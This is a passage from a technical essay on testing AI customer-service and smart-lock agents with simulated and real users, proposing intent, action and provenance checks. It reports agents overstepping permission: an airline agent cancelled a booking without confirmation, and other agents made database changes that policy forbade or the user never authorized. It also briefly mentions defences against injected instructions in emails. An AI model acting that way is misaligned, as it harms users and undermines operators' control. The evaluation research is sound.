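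However, the participants were only playing customers, and they may have misread a role or forgotten one of its conditions. A real customer knows which order they want to return, so the 63.6% may underestimate how well the agent would do with customers who care about the result.

### Who decides whether the agent succeeded?

The participants also judged whether the agent had completed their task. They said it succeeded in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench's automatic grader had failed, and that it was unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the runs the grader had passed.

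If the 63.6% success rate covers the same 495 conversations, the grader and the participants disagreed about roughly 230 of them, or 47%. But the overall success rate according to the participants would be about 68%, close to the grader's. So an agent's average score can look reasonable even when people and the grader disagree about nearly half of the conversations.

The grader may have been right in some of the disputed cases. A customer may be satisfied with a refund without noticing that it went to the wrong card, or may call a task unsuccessful when the agent was right to refuse it. The grader passed 81% of the runs in which participants said that company policy had prevented success and the agent had explained this clearly. The task set also contains known errors. To find out whether the grader or the participant was right, someone would have to compare the conversation, the policy and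 the database in each disputed case.

### Are simulated users too easy?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users can underestimate an agent's success with real people on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. They first ran GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. Success ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They then had people in four countries attempt 18 of the tasks. Success on the hardest tasks was 0% with simulated users and 30.8% with participants in the United States, while on moderately difficult tasks it was 60% with simulated users and 39.0% with the U.S. participants.

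The first result seems to contradict the idea of an easy mode, but the designs differ in an important way:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks completed by people | 165, airline and retail | 18, retail |
| Participants | 451, United States | About 340, United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| How they defined difficulty | Average success across all simulators | Success in five runs with one simulator |
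| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (United States) |
| Success with simulators | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |

Seshadri and colleagues defined their hardest tasks as those where all five simulated runs had failed, so success with people could only be equal or higher. Some of these tasks may have failed all five runs by chance, since a task with a true success rate of 30.8% would fail five times in a row about 16% of the time ($0.692^5 \approx 0.16$). Each level also had only three tasks. When the researchers later asked the simulator to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, so the levels weren't very stable.

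Rerunning the original simulator on the same tasks would show how much of the 30.8-point gap is due to this selection. Selection explains the gap on moderate tasks less well, because a task that succeeded in three of five runs could do better or worse the next time. Both studies also found lower overall success with people than with most or all of the simulators in the comparison. Simulators therefore seem somewhat too easy on average, but the exception for hard tasks needs further testing.

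Part of the difference comes from users' mistakes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and the agent alone for 24.5%. With simulators, they blamed the user alone for 40.0% and the agent alone for 48.9%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would focus on the agent's errors and might overlook the need to help users who misunderstand a question or forget a condition.

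### Some groups do worse

The gap between simulated and real users also depended on who the people were. In the United States, the study compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English:

| Participants | Agent success | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

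The simulated success rate on these tasks was 50.0%, so a company relying on it would estimate the first group's average success almost correctly but overestimate the second's by more than 10 points. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% compared with 33.4%, but only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group.

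Among participants aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. The differences between countries weren't statistically significant. The calibration error was 18.9 points for Indian participants, as high as for young speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English.

### Attempts to make simulators better

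ToolTurns uses a second call to the language model to check each simulated message for 11 kinds of fault, such as repeating a request or ignoring the agent's question. If it finds any, a third call rewrites the message. When Gholami and colleagues tried this on 1,272 messages, the system rewrote 536. A separate check using fixed rules found 335 defects in the originals and 197 in the rewritten versions, a fall of 41.2%. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs, human annotators preferred the rewritten message 63.3% of the time.

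Rewriting helped most when the simulator had ignored what the agent said or had failed to move the task forward. In those cases, annotators preferred the rewritten message about three times in four. When the only complaint was a reused sentence pattern, their preference could have been due to chance. When the checker called a message too wordy, annotators preferred the original in 14 of 19 cases, probably because the shorter version left out something useful.

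These repairs barely changed an automatic rating of whole conversations, which rose from 0.862 to 0.871. That rating is a poor guide to whether a simulator resembles people. The same language-model judge rated simulated users as more realistic (0.766) than the users in human-written conversations (0.576), though the human-written conversations were often shorter and involved a different assistant.

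Asking a simulator to behave more like a person can make it less realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Over 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but it used emotional language less often. The share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for humans. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

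Narrower instructions had mixed effects. When Seshadri and colleagues limited the simulator's politeness, its results moved closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but further from those of Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a typical name and a home city reduced the calibration error for India by 7.9 points, raised it for Kenya by 8.6 and hardly changed it for Nigeria.

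A more promising approach learns from recorded conversations. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, trained a system to turn a person's behavior in a conversation into written instructions for a simulator. They tested it against 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. It reproduced people's success rates and the agent's typical failures better than other persona-based methods. They also found that the methods that sounded most human didn't necessarily reproduce success rates best, so developers have to check both.

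### What a smaller human check can add

Simulators are still the practical choice for most testing. A developer can run thousands of conversations overnight, repeat them after every change to the agent, and give every agent the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping simulators for these broad comparisons and having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and a range of difficulty. The developer can then report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions are the same with real people.

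The two human studies don't show whether agents rank in the same order with real people as with simulated users, because people talked to only one agent in each. If simulation raised every agent's score by 10 points, the ranking would stay the same. But the effect of reply style in Teja and colleagues' experiment suggests that simulation could raise some agents' scores more than others. A human check should therefore include at least two agents, preferably ones with similar simulated scores and different ways of talking to users.

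Such a check need not be large. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to complete four tasks in 35 to 40 minutes. At that pace, 200 conversations with each of two agents would take about 60 to 65 hours of participants' time. If both agents succeed about 60% of the time, the difference between them could be measured to within roughly 10 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if each person completes several tasks. That is precise enough to show that an agent with a clear lead in simulation does much worse with people, but not to separate two nearly equal agents.

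## How could intent be checked while the user is still supplying it?

Feng and colleagues' intent-consistency check has a language model judge whether a reworded request still expresses a known intent. They reason that this is usually easier than inferring the intent from scratch. A tester can keep this advantage in a conversation by writing down, before the run starts, what the simulated user wants. But the user may spread that intent across several messages or change it halfway through.

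Published systems already do parts of such a check, but nobody appears to have combined them. The three checks and the rules for the lock below are therefore an untested proposal.

### A record of what the user wants

Developers of older dialogue systems solved a similar problem with dialogue state tracking. After each message, a tracker rereads the conversation and fills in a fixed list of slots, such as the price range and area for a restaurant search. In an example from *Scalable Neural Dialogue State Tracking* (2019), a user wants a moderately priced restaurant in the west part of town, so the tracker records a moderate price range and the area "west".

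*Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes two special values that a slot can also hold. "None" means the user hasn't specified the detail, and "Dontcare" means the user has no preference. An agent should ask about an important detail marked "None" but can choose for itself when the user doesn't care. In the lock example, Tom's hours start as "None", while the spelling of his name on the guest list might be "Dontcare".

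Researchers usually score a tracker by joint goal accuracy, which counts a turn as correct only if the whole state is right, or by slot accuracy, which scores each slot separately. If a tracker for the lock's four parameters gets only the start time wrong and never corrects it, it still has three of the four slots right but fails on joint goal accuracy in every later turn. According to *Do you follow me?* (2022), slot accuracy tends to overstate a tracker's performance because most slots go unmentioned in any one turn, while joint goal accuracy can penalize a single early error too heavily. A tester would do better to record the turn in which an error first appears.

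Slots are too limited for most agents. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) points out that the older trackers weren't designed for open-ended tasks with changing constraints and several linked goals. Its system separates facts that tools return from judgments about the user's task. A list of current values also falls short for testing because it doesn't show whether the user supplied a value, the agent assumed it, or it replaced an earlier one.

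A tester could therefore replace the single intent $I(u)$ with three records, updated at every turn $t$:

- $I_t$ is the full intent, including details the user hasn't mentioned.
- $R_t$ is the part the user has revealed so far.
- $L_t$ is a log of revisions, with the old and new values.

The separation of full from revealed intent follows Tack and colleagues, and the log is an addition. For the lock, the records might look like this:

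| The user's message | Full intent | Revealed so far | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let Tom in tomorrow" | Tom, tomorrow, 10:00 to 11:00 | Tom, tomorrow | None |
| "Ten to eleven" | Tom, tomorrow, 10:00 to 11:00 | Tom, tomorrow, 10:00 to 11:00 | None |
| "He's running late, make it eleven to twelve" | Tom, tomorrow, 11:00 to 12:00 | Tom, tomorrow, 11:00 to 12:00 | 10:00 to 11:00 became 11:00 to 12:00 |

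The user's intent changes when Tom calls to say he'll be late, before the agent hears about it. If the agent grants access from ten to eleven in the meantime, it has done nothing wrong, although it will have to correct the hours later.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, show why revisions should be recorded separately. They treat an intent as a set of goals that the user can add, delete or replace. Some of their conversations include a decoy, a condition that the user states and later withdraws. They keep a decoy only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict, so an agent that follows the withdrawn condition fails.

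Eight models each fully solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final intent directly, but only 18% to 26% in the conversations where the user changed the request most often. Little of this drop was due to the number of messages. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for a long conversation without changes, and 0.469 for an equally long one with changes. Few real users would change their minds as often as these simulated ones, since the hardest conversations in a related calibration run averaged 37 turns. In that run, however, scores on function-calling tasks rose as the number of changes increased.

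Keeping an explicit list of current requirements raised one agent's average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Giving the agent the correct final intent instead raised the score only to 0.549. An agent can therefore have an accurate statement of what the user wants and still act on something else, so a tester has to check its actions too.

### Three checks on one run

A single-request test first confirms that the new wording keeps the intent, then looks at what the agent did. In a conversation, a bad result may come from a simulated user who said the wrong thing or an agent that acted too soon. A good result can hide the same faults. Three separate checks would distinguish these cases:

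- The message check compares each user message with the full intent at that point, $I_t$.
- The action check asks whether the agent had grounds for each action when it took it.
- The result check compares the final state with the latest intent, $I_T$.

For the action check, let $O_{t,k}$ be all the tool results the agent has received before step $k$ of turn $t$, and let $D$ be the defaults that the user or the company's policy allows. A parameter value $v$ in that step is justified if

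$$v \text{ follows from } R_t \cup O_{t,k} \cup D.$$

Cao and colleagues apply a similar rule to an agent's statements, which may contain only data that its tools have already returned.

Here is how the three checks would judge some invented runs in which the user wants Tom to have access from ten to eleven:

| What happens | Message check | Action check | Result check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for the hours and grants them | Pass | Pass | Pass |
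| The agent guesses ten to eleven without asking | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The simulated user says "nine to ten" by mistake, and the agent grants that | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The user gives the hours, but the agent grants the whole day | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The user changes the hours to eleven to twelve, and the agent leaves the old access in place | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The agent in the last run had good grounds for everything it did, but it failed to make a change that the user asked for. The agent that guessed got Tom in at the right time, but it didn't have good grounds for its guess, so the next visitor may not get in when they should.

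*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of such a lucky guess. An agent had to set a ticket's priority based on two counts, and it chose priority 2 without properly establishing them. The choice was correct only because the true counts, 20 and 18, happened to lead to the same priority.

Some graders already use a form of the action check. One grader in *UniACE* (2026) has instructions to fail an agent that invents a value but accept a value that the agent correctly infers from the context. Graders need to allow such inferences. If the user says "He's coming at ten for an hour," the agent can reasonably infer an end time of 11:00, but a program that searches the conversation for that exact value would wrongly fail the agent.

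A tester can also detect guessing without judging individual inferences by giving several simulated users the same opening message but different hidden hours. Suppose four users all begin with "Let Tom in tomorrow" but want nine to ten, ten to eleven, two to three, and four to five. An agent that never asks sees the same text each time, so its guesses can satisfy at most a quarter of these users on average, while an agent that asks can satisfy them all. If the agent that never asks satisfies more than a quarter over many runs, the simulated users are probably revealing the hours too early.

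*UserProxyBench* (2026) lists 19 kinds of simulator error that a message check might look for, in four groups: revealing information too early, stating things without a basis, departing from the goal, and withholding what the agent needs. In one run, the simulated customer gave a name and phone number in the opening message, before the agent asked for either. In another, the customer claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never did. Both runs are listed with a reward of 1, so a grader that checked only the outcome would not have flagged them. A message check therefore has to examine when the simulated customer reveals information as well as whether its statements are true.

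Judging actions is hard, even for a language model with the whole transcript. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 airline and retail conversations and had two people label 120 of them. In 11 of those, the agent had changed the database when policy forbade it. A language model acting as judge passed at least ten of the 11, even when it could read the policy. A stronger judge passed six without the policy document. When given the document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

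A rule that checked whether the database changed when the task called for it, and stayed the same when it didn't, caught all 11 without a language model. But the rule relied on the benchmark's answer key, and it would miss an agent that granted access for the wrong hours, because a change was due and one occurred. The action check could use code to compare parameters with recorded values and use a model only for the inferences.

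Both would need the full record. Im also tested safeguards that reviewed each database change before it happened. These safeguards read a summary that left out facts such as an order's status and the customer's proof of identity, and they rejected valid requests.

### Changing how the user behaves

Software testers call the rule behind a metamorphic test a metamorphic relation. For a single request, the tester varies only the wording, but in a conversation the tester can keep the user's hidden intent fixed and vary how the user behaves.

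Let $b$ and $b'$ be two ways for a user to pursue the same final intent, and let $s(b)$ and $s(b')$ be the final states they lead to. The relation is

$$s(b) \equiv s(b'),$$

where $\equiv$ means that the states agree on everything the user or the company cares about. On the lock, this gives rules about timing, order and revision.

Under the timing rule, Tom should end up with the same access whether the user writes "Let Tom in tomorrow from ten to eleven" or gives the hours only when asked. The agent may need no questions in the first case and one or two in the second, and the identifier it gets for Tom may differ. Asking for the hours anyway in the first case wastes the user's time but doesn't break the rule. A separate count of unnecessary questions would record that waste.

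Under the order rule, a user who says "Someone needs to get in tomorrow from ten to eleven" and then "It's Tom" should get the same result as a user who names Tom first. Weak evidence suggests that models break rules like this. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) reports that reordering the turns of artificial dialogues changed 8.5% to 18.5% of the answers from two Gemini models. The researchers left this result out of their main findings because they had scored the dialogue tests in different ways.

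The revision rule compares a user who asks for ten to eleven with one who first says nine to ten and then changes it to ten to eleven. In both cases, Tom should be able to enter from ten to eleven and at no other time. If the agent has already granted access from nine to ten, it will need extra calls to remove it. The final states may differ if the agent did something it can't undo. For example, an agent that has sent Tom a message saying "nine o'clock" can't take it back, so the test should accept a second message that corrects the time.

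Some published tests use similar rules. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compares end states after reordering a task's constraints, splitting its instructions or adding a correction. However, these changes are all made within one task description, so the agent can read the correction before it acts. The success rate over 160 runs fell from 96.9% with the original descriptions to 88.1% with the stronger changes, or 14 fewer successes. Those changes combined corrections with paraphrases and irrelevant details, so we can't tell how much the corrections contributed.

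*MORTAR* (Guo, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) varies whole conversations, though it tests question answering without tools. It shuffles, removes or repeats a user's questions, then checks whether the answers change as they should. Across eight systems, this exposed 51% more errors per test case than the best method that altered single questions.

Their experiment also shows the main difficulty with the order rule, which is that shuffling questions can change what they mean. "How old is he?" may refer to Alex in the original conversation and to Bob after a shuffle, so a different answer is correct. Guo and colleagues have a language model rewrite each question so that it makes sense alone, then compare the rewritten questions and their answers. If the meaning has changed, they expect the answer to change too.

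A lock test needs the same precaution. In "Give him ten to eleven", "him" could mean Tom or the electrician, depending on the message before it. Swapping "ten to eleven" with a later "make it eleven to twelve" also changes the user's final wish. The order rule should therefore apply only to details that don't refer to or replace one another. It also shouldn't apply to the order of whole tasks, since an early action can block a later one, as the bank dispute did in τ-Knowledge.

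Removing a required detail should change what the agent does. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generates tests for this with instructions such as "omit one required input". In one of its examples, a bank agent should refuse to raise a customer's daily cash limit if the customer has correctly given only one of four personal details, but may accept the same request after two. For the lock, a tester could remove "ten to eleven" and check that the agent asks for the hours.

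### Searching for difficult conversations

*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) comes closest to extending the single-request method. Its system, StressSim, keeps a simulated user's goal fixed and searches for user behavior that makes the agent fail. One component tracks which parts of the goal are complete, another plans the user's next move, and a third writes the message. After each batch of conversations, a language model uses the transcripts to rewrite the planner's instructions, favoring plans that lower the agent's success without making the user unrealistic.

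The difficult simulated users often held back an identifier, a constraint or a later goal until a certain stage of the conversation. On 50 retail tasks from τ-bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 58.8% of single attempts with ordinary simulated users and 38.4% with difficult ones. The share of tasks it solved in all four attempts fell from 32.0% to 10.0%. The agents could usually still complete a task at least once, so the difficult users mainly made them less consistent.

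StressSim also checks that the user behaved plausibly and supplied all the necessary information, and it discards runs that fail. This rule could hide the error that a lock test should catch. If the agent grants access for the whole day without asking about hours and the user never mentions them, the test would discard the run because the user didn't supply all the information. A message check avoids this by judging only what the user said and whether the user answered the agent's questions. The rule probably had a limited effect on the published results, because at least 90% of StressSim's conversations were valid on the first attempt in every setting.

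Deciding what the user has revealed is difficult. Two people who each labeled 100 conversations agreed well on most aspects of the user's behavior, but only moderately on whether the user had given all the required information (kappa of 0.53). The record $R_t$ is likely to be similarly uncertain, so a person should check a sample of it.

The log-likelihood score used to rank reworded requests could also be applied to a conversation. Let $h_t$ be the conversation and tool results so far. If $h_t$ replaces the reworded request, the small model's score for a parameter value $v$ becomes $\ell_t(v) = \ell(v \mid h_t)$.

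The score is meaningful only if the tester chooses a value of $v$ that the agent should be able to work out by that point in the conversation. Before the user has given any hours, no agent could know the answer, so a low score for "10:00" doesn't show that the conversation is confusing.

After a revision, a comparison of the new and old values would be more useful:

$$m_t = \ell_t(v_{\text{new}}) - \ell_t(v_{\text{old}}).$$

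Suppose the user has changed the start time from ten to eleven, and the small model gives "11:00" a probability of 0.3 and "10:00" a probability of 0.5. Then $m_t = \log(0.3/0.5) \approx -0.51$. The negative result means the model still gives the outdated time a higher probability, so the tester should try this conversation early.

Ranking also saves less work than for single requests. A tester can rank 15 reworded requests before running the agent, but $h_t$ includes the agent's replies. The tester would therefore have to run the agent up to turn $t$, rank several possible user messages, and continue with the most promising ones.

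It is also unclear whether a small model would predict a strong agent's mistakes. Sharma and colleagues developed tactics against GPT-5.4 nano, then tried them on other models. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of success in all four attempts fell from 32.0% to 18.4%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's fell only from 29.6% to 26.4%. Tactics developed against GPT-5.6 Sol itself lowered its rate to 11.2%. These results are a reason for caution but not a direct test, because Sharma and colleagues didn't use likelihood scores.

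### One run of each is not enough

As with reworded requests, two runs can differ by chance alone, and in a conversation the simulated user varies as well as the agent. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time with both kinds of user and is run once with each, one run will succeed and the other will fail in $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of comparisons.

The rules for conversations should therefore concern success rates:

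$$P(\text{success} \mid b) = P(\text{success} \mid b').$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs when the user gives Tom's hours at once and 65% when the user waits to be asked. With ten runs of each, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 39 points. With 100 runs of each, it is about 12 points, which is small enough to suggest a real effect. Developers who only need to know whether the agent generally handles late details worse can spread these runs over many tasks.

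Both sets of runs should use the same simulator model and the same rule for discarding conversations, and the number discarded from each set should be counted. After a search for difficult behavior, the comparison should also use fresh runs, because the search partly selects behavior that seemed difficult only by chance.

### What if the user hasn't decided?

All three checks assume that the user wants something definite before the agent asks, but sometimes the user decides while answering. Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I let Tom in from nine to five?" and the user, who hasn't thought about it, says "Sure." Access for the whole day was an error when the agent assumed it, but now the user has agreed to it. The agent passes every check, although it may have talked the user into giving Tom more access than he needs.

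Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, draw on older research holding that people often construct preferences during an interaction instead of recalling them. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or first ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation.

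These figures show that people can answer when they get help, but not that their answers are stable. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a study of people describing what they wanted from a feed, participants sometimes answered questions they had no strong feelings about. They also adopted, edited or reacted against the system's suggestions.

Clarifying questions may not help a user who hasn't formed a preference. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who start with a vague wish, such as a poem that includes an animal, and recognize more specific wishes only when the assistant raises them. When told to help users discover what they wanted, Llama-3.1-8B mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and the share of wishes it uncovered in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3-8B, given the same instruction, offered concrete options,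 and the share it uncovered in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

Neither simulation fully answers the objection. Saracay and colleagues give each simulated shopper a particular item to find, and Kim and colleagues give each user a hidden tree of preferences. The assistant can uncover these preferences but can't create new ones, and users never abandon a preference once they've formed it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant may have more influence over a real user who starts without any direction.

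The objection matters less when something outside the conversation determines the detail. Tom's appointment is at ten whether or not the agent asks, and an account number doesn't depend on how the agent words its question. The objection matters much more for shopping, writing and other tasks where the user is still exploring.

When the user hasn't decided a detail, a tester could replace the single correct value with conditions that any acceptable result must meet. For example, Tom must be able to enter while he is working, and nobody else may gain access. The result check would accept any hours that meet these conditions, and the action check would still require the user to approve the hours before the agent grants them.

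The tester could also measure steering directly by having the agent offer similar users different suggestions. If users asked "nine to five?" usually accept the whole day and users asked "ten to eleven?" usually accept one hour, the agent's question is helping to determine the outcome. The test would need real people, because a simulated user that agrees too readily would exaggerate the effect.

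## How could intent be checked along a chain of calls, and what would it cost?

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Let Tom in from 10 to 11 tomorrow." The request seems complete, but when the agent looks Tom up, it finds two guests with that name. The request is now underspecified, and the agent should ask which Tom the user means before it grants access. Feng and colleagues sort each request as valid, invalid or underspecified before the run starts, so their test would still expect a call here and would mark the question as an error.

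The test classes for a chain must therefore cover both what the user says and what the tools return. Published systems trace where values come from, stop unsafe calls and generate tests from maps of how tools depend on each other. None of them seems to combine these methods with an intent-consistency check, so the combined test for the lock is a proposal and its costs are estimates.

### Two guests called Tom

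Suppose the lock has a function that searches the guest list. Its results fall into at least five classes:

| Search result | What the agent should do | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One Tom | Use his identifier | Register him a second time |
| No Tom | Register him | Invent an identifier |
| Two Toms | Ask which one, with details that tell them apart | Pick the first |
| An out-of-date list | Search again before granting access | Use the identifier of a guest someone has since deleted |
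| An error | Try again, then tell the user | Report that Tom has access |

A tester can produce these results on demand by replacing the real search with a prepared reply. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes replacing the language model with prepared replies instead, so that developers can test the surrounding software repeatably. That method can't show what the model would do about two Toms, so this test needs the real model.

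Agents handle this kind of ambiguity badly. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tests search agents on questions that can refer to several things. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8% of them correctly, compared with 81.0% of unambiguous questions. Agents that searched a lot before guessing did worse than agents that guessed immediately. The paper attributes this to the fact that these agents had often seen several candidates but didn't ask about them. They may also have searched longer because their questions were harder, so the comparison doesn't show that searching did harm.

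*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) studied agents that choose the right tool but apply it to the wrong person, document or event. It tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when there are several people called Alex. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but with the four ordinary methods they acted on the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. With the simplest method, they chose the wrong target in every run where the user had referred to an event by its time, in 20% of runs with a shared name, and in none where the difficulty was a similar document version or customer account.

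The researchers then added a gate, which let an agent act only if one candidate fit clearly better than the others. The gate eliminated wrong targets, preventing 26.0 points of errors, but task success fell 42.3 points, from 74.0% to 31.7%. Only about 8% of the runs had no recoverable answer, so most of the agents it stopped could have worked out the target. However, the test ended when the agent asked for clarification. With a real user, an answer such as "Tom the plumber" would presumably let the agent finish much of the work the gate blocked.

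### Where did each value come from?

Provenance is a record of where something came from. A provenance check puts the action check from the previous section into practice by recording which user message, tool result or documented default supplied each value in a call. In a correct run of the lock example in which Tom is a new guest, the last call would have this record:

| Parameter | Value | Source |
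|---|---|---|
| guest_ids | G-417 | The result of AddGuest |
| permanent | false | The user named an end time |
| start_time | 10:00 tomorrow | The user's message and today's date |
| end_time | 11:00 tomorrow | The user's message and today's date |

If the agent writes G-500 instead, and no message or result contains that identifier, the call fails the check. A format check would miss the error. According to *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026), format checks catch tools that don't exist, missing or invented parameters, and values of the wrong type, but some wrong calls look exactly like valid ones.

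Several systems keep records of this kind, mostly to stop attackers who hide instructions in web pages or emails. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) draws a graph that links each argument of a call to the user's prompt or to the earlier calls that supplied it, and treats a source it can't find as hostile. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), each value carries a set of origins $O$ and a trust level $\tau$. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps every origin and the lower level of trust:

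$$\text{merge}\bigl(\langle O_1, \tau_1 \rangle, \langle O_2, \tau_2 \rangle\bigr) = \langle O_1 \cup O_2,\ \min(\tau_1, \tau_2) \rangle.$$

If the agent takes "ten" from the user and the date from an email, the start time comes from both sources and is only as trustworthy as the email. A tester could use the same record of origins to find ordinary mistakes.

Published rules differ on whether the agent may infer a value. *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, accepts only values that appear word for word in an allowed source, and rejects even "obvious" values that don't. Alkhouli and colleagues likewise told their judge to require an explicit mention, with airport codes as the example. Either rule would reject a correct date that the agent worked out from "tomorrow". *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) also accepts values that the user supplied implicitly, but still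 counts a lucky guess as an error. This is the better rule for the lock, although someone has to decide what "implicitly" covers.

Searching the record for a value isn't enough, because the value may be there for another reason. Suppose G-388 belongs to Anna and appeared in an earlier list of guests. If the agent grants access to G-388 when the user meant Tom, a text search will find the identifier and pass the call. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) avoids this by tracing the facts behind a value as well as the value itself. Here the identifier must belong to Tom, and nothing in the record shows that G-388 does.

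A tester can also check provenance by experiment. Let $o$ be the tool results in a run, $\pi(o)$ the calls the agent makes after seeing them, and $\sigma$ a change that swaps every identifier for a new one. The calls should change in the same way:

$$\pi(\sigma(o)) = \sigma(\pi(o)).$$

If AddGuest returns G-902 instead of G-417, the agent should grant access to G-902 and do everything else as before. This applies an intent-consistency check to a tool's output instead of the user's wording. The check needs no language model as judge, but every comparison takes at least two runs.

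### The right source and the wrong Tom

An agent that finds two guests named Tom and picks one will pass all of these checks, because its identifier comes from the guest list and belongs to a Tom. A provenance check must therefore also require that only one candidate fits what the user has said and what the tools have returned. Suresh Babu and Indukuri define a reference as ambiguous when more than one candidate remains plausible, and that definition would work here.

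Chen and colleagues applied a similar test by hand to their smart-glasses agents. They reviewed 78 runs that had ended in the right state and asked whether the agent knew which item the user meant before choosing it. The agent could have known from the user's reply or from what it saw, or it could have chosen while two items were still possible. The reviewers needed another category for runs where the record didn't show which had happened, and a lock tester would probably need one too.

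Provenance also can't show whether the agent understood its source. If the lock reports times in UTC and the agent copies "10:00" as local time, the provenance record will be correct but Tom will arrive at the wrong hour. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, makes the general point that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. None of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the complete chain from original source to final action.

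### Checking before the call

A provenance check could run at the end of the chain, but some actions can't be undone. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested customer service agents by having a simulated customer ask to cancel a booking and then withdraw the request in the next message. By then, an airline agent had already canceled the $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. In the lock example, the agent can revoke the wrong Tom's access at noon, but he may have been in the house since ten.

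*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that intercepts each call before it reaches the tool. The system takes a fresh snapshot of the database, gives it a version number and checks the call against the snapshot. A user's confirmation applies only to the exact action and version the user saw, and the agent can use it only once. This deals with out-of-date results, because the confirmation no longer counts if, for example, someone deletes Tom from the guest list after the user says yes. *StateMirror* (2026) applies the same idea to programming agents, for instance by checking that a test exists before the agent tries to run it.

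Nothing done to a simulated lock is irreversible, but timing still matters for scoring. If the second Tom joins the guest list after the agent searches, the agent didn't guess, even though a check at the end of the run would suggest that it did.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of email, calendar and ticket tasks, reports that a policy of confirming first cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but also lowered task completion by 13 to 17 points. No user answered the agents' questions in this test either, so completion would probably fall less in a real conversation.

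### What counts as a correct chain?

Some correct runs of the lock task would fail a check against either a fixed list of calls or a single expected database. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice agents, compares a hash of the final database with a hash of the expected one, so any difference fails the run. This works because each simulated caller follows a decision tree that leaves only one right outcome.

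A more suitable answer for the lock has two parts. Let $G$ be the set of acceptable end states and $A$ the set of changes the user has permitted. If $s_T$ is the final state and $W(\tau)$ is the set of changes the agent made along the way, the run passes if

$$s_T \in G \quad \text{and} \quad W(\tau) \subseteq A.$$

For the lock, $G$ contains every state in which the right Tom can enter from ten to eleven and nobody else has gained access. $A$ might contain registering Tom, granting him access for that hour and turning on remote access. Opening the door to test the connection isn't in $A$, so the run fails if the agent does this, even if it locks the door again. Because everything outside $A$ is forbidden, the tester doesn't have to think of every possible accident, but a harmless change also fails if nobody thought to permit it.

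*Task Success Is Not Enough* uses this two-part answer. In 2,211 runs with 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also included an unauthorized change. This figure is somewhat inflated because 45 of the 201 tasks were ambiguous and called only for a question. Those tasks set no goal that a run could fail, so every run on them counted as meeting the goal. On the other tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

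Agents changed something before asking in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous tasks. The rate was 76.1% when the target belonged to a linked structure, such as an email thread or a recurring meeting, and 10.6% when it stood alone. The higher figure comes from only eight tasks. The agents could also read the whole starting state in their prompt, and an agent that has to search to discover the second Tom might do better or worse.

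### From 31 tests to 4,560

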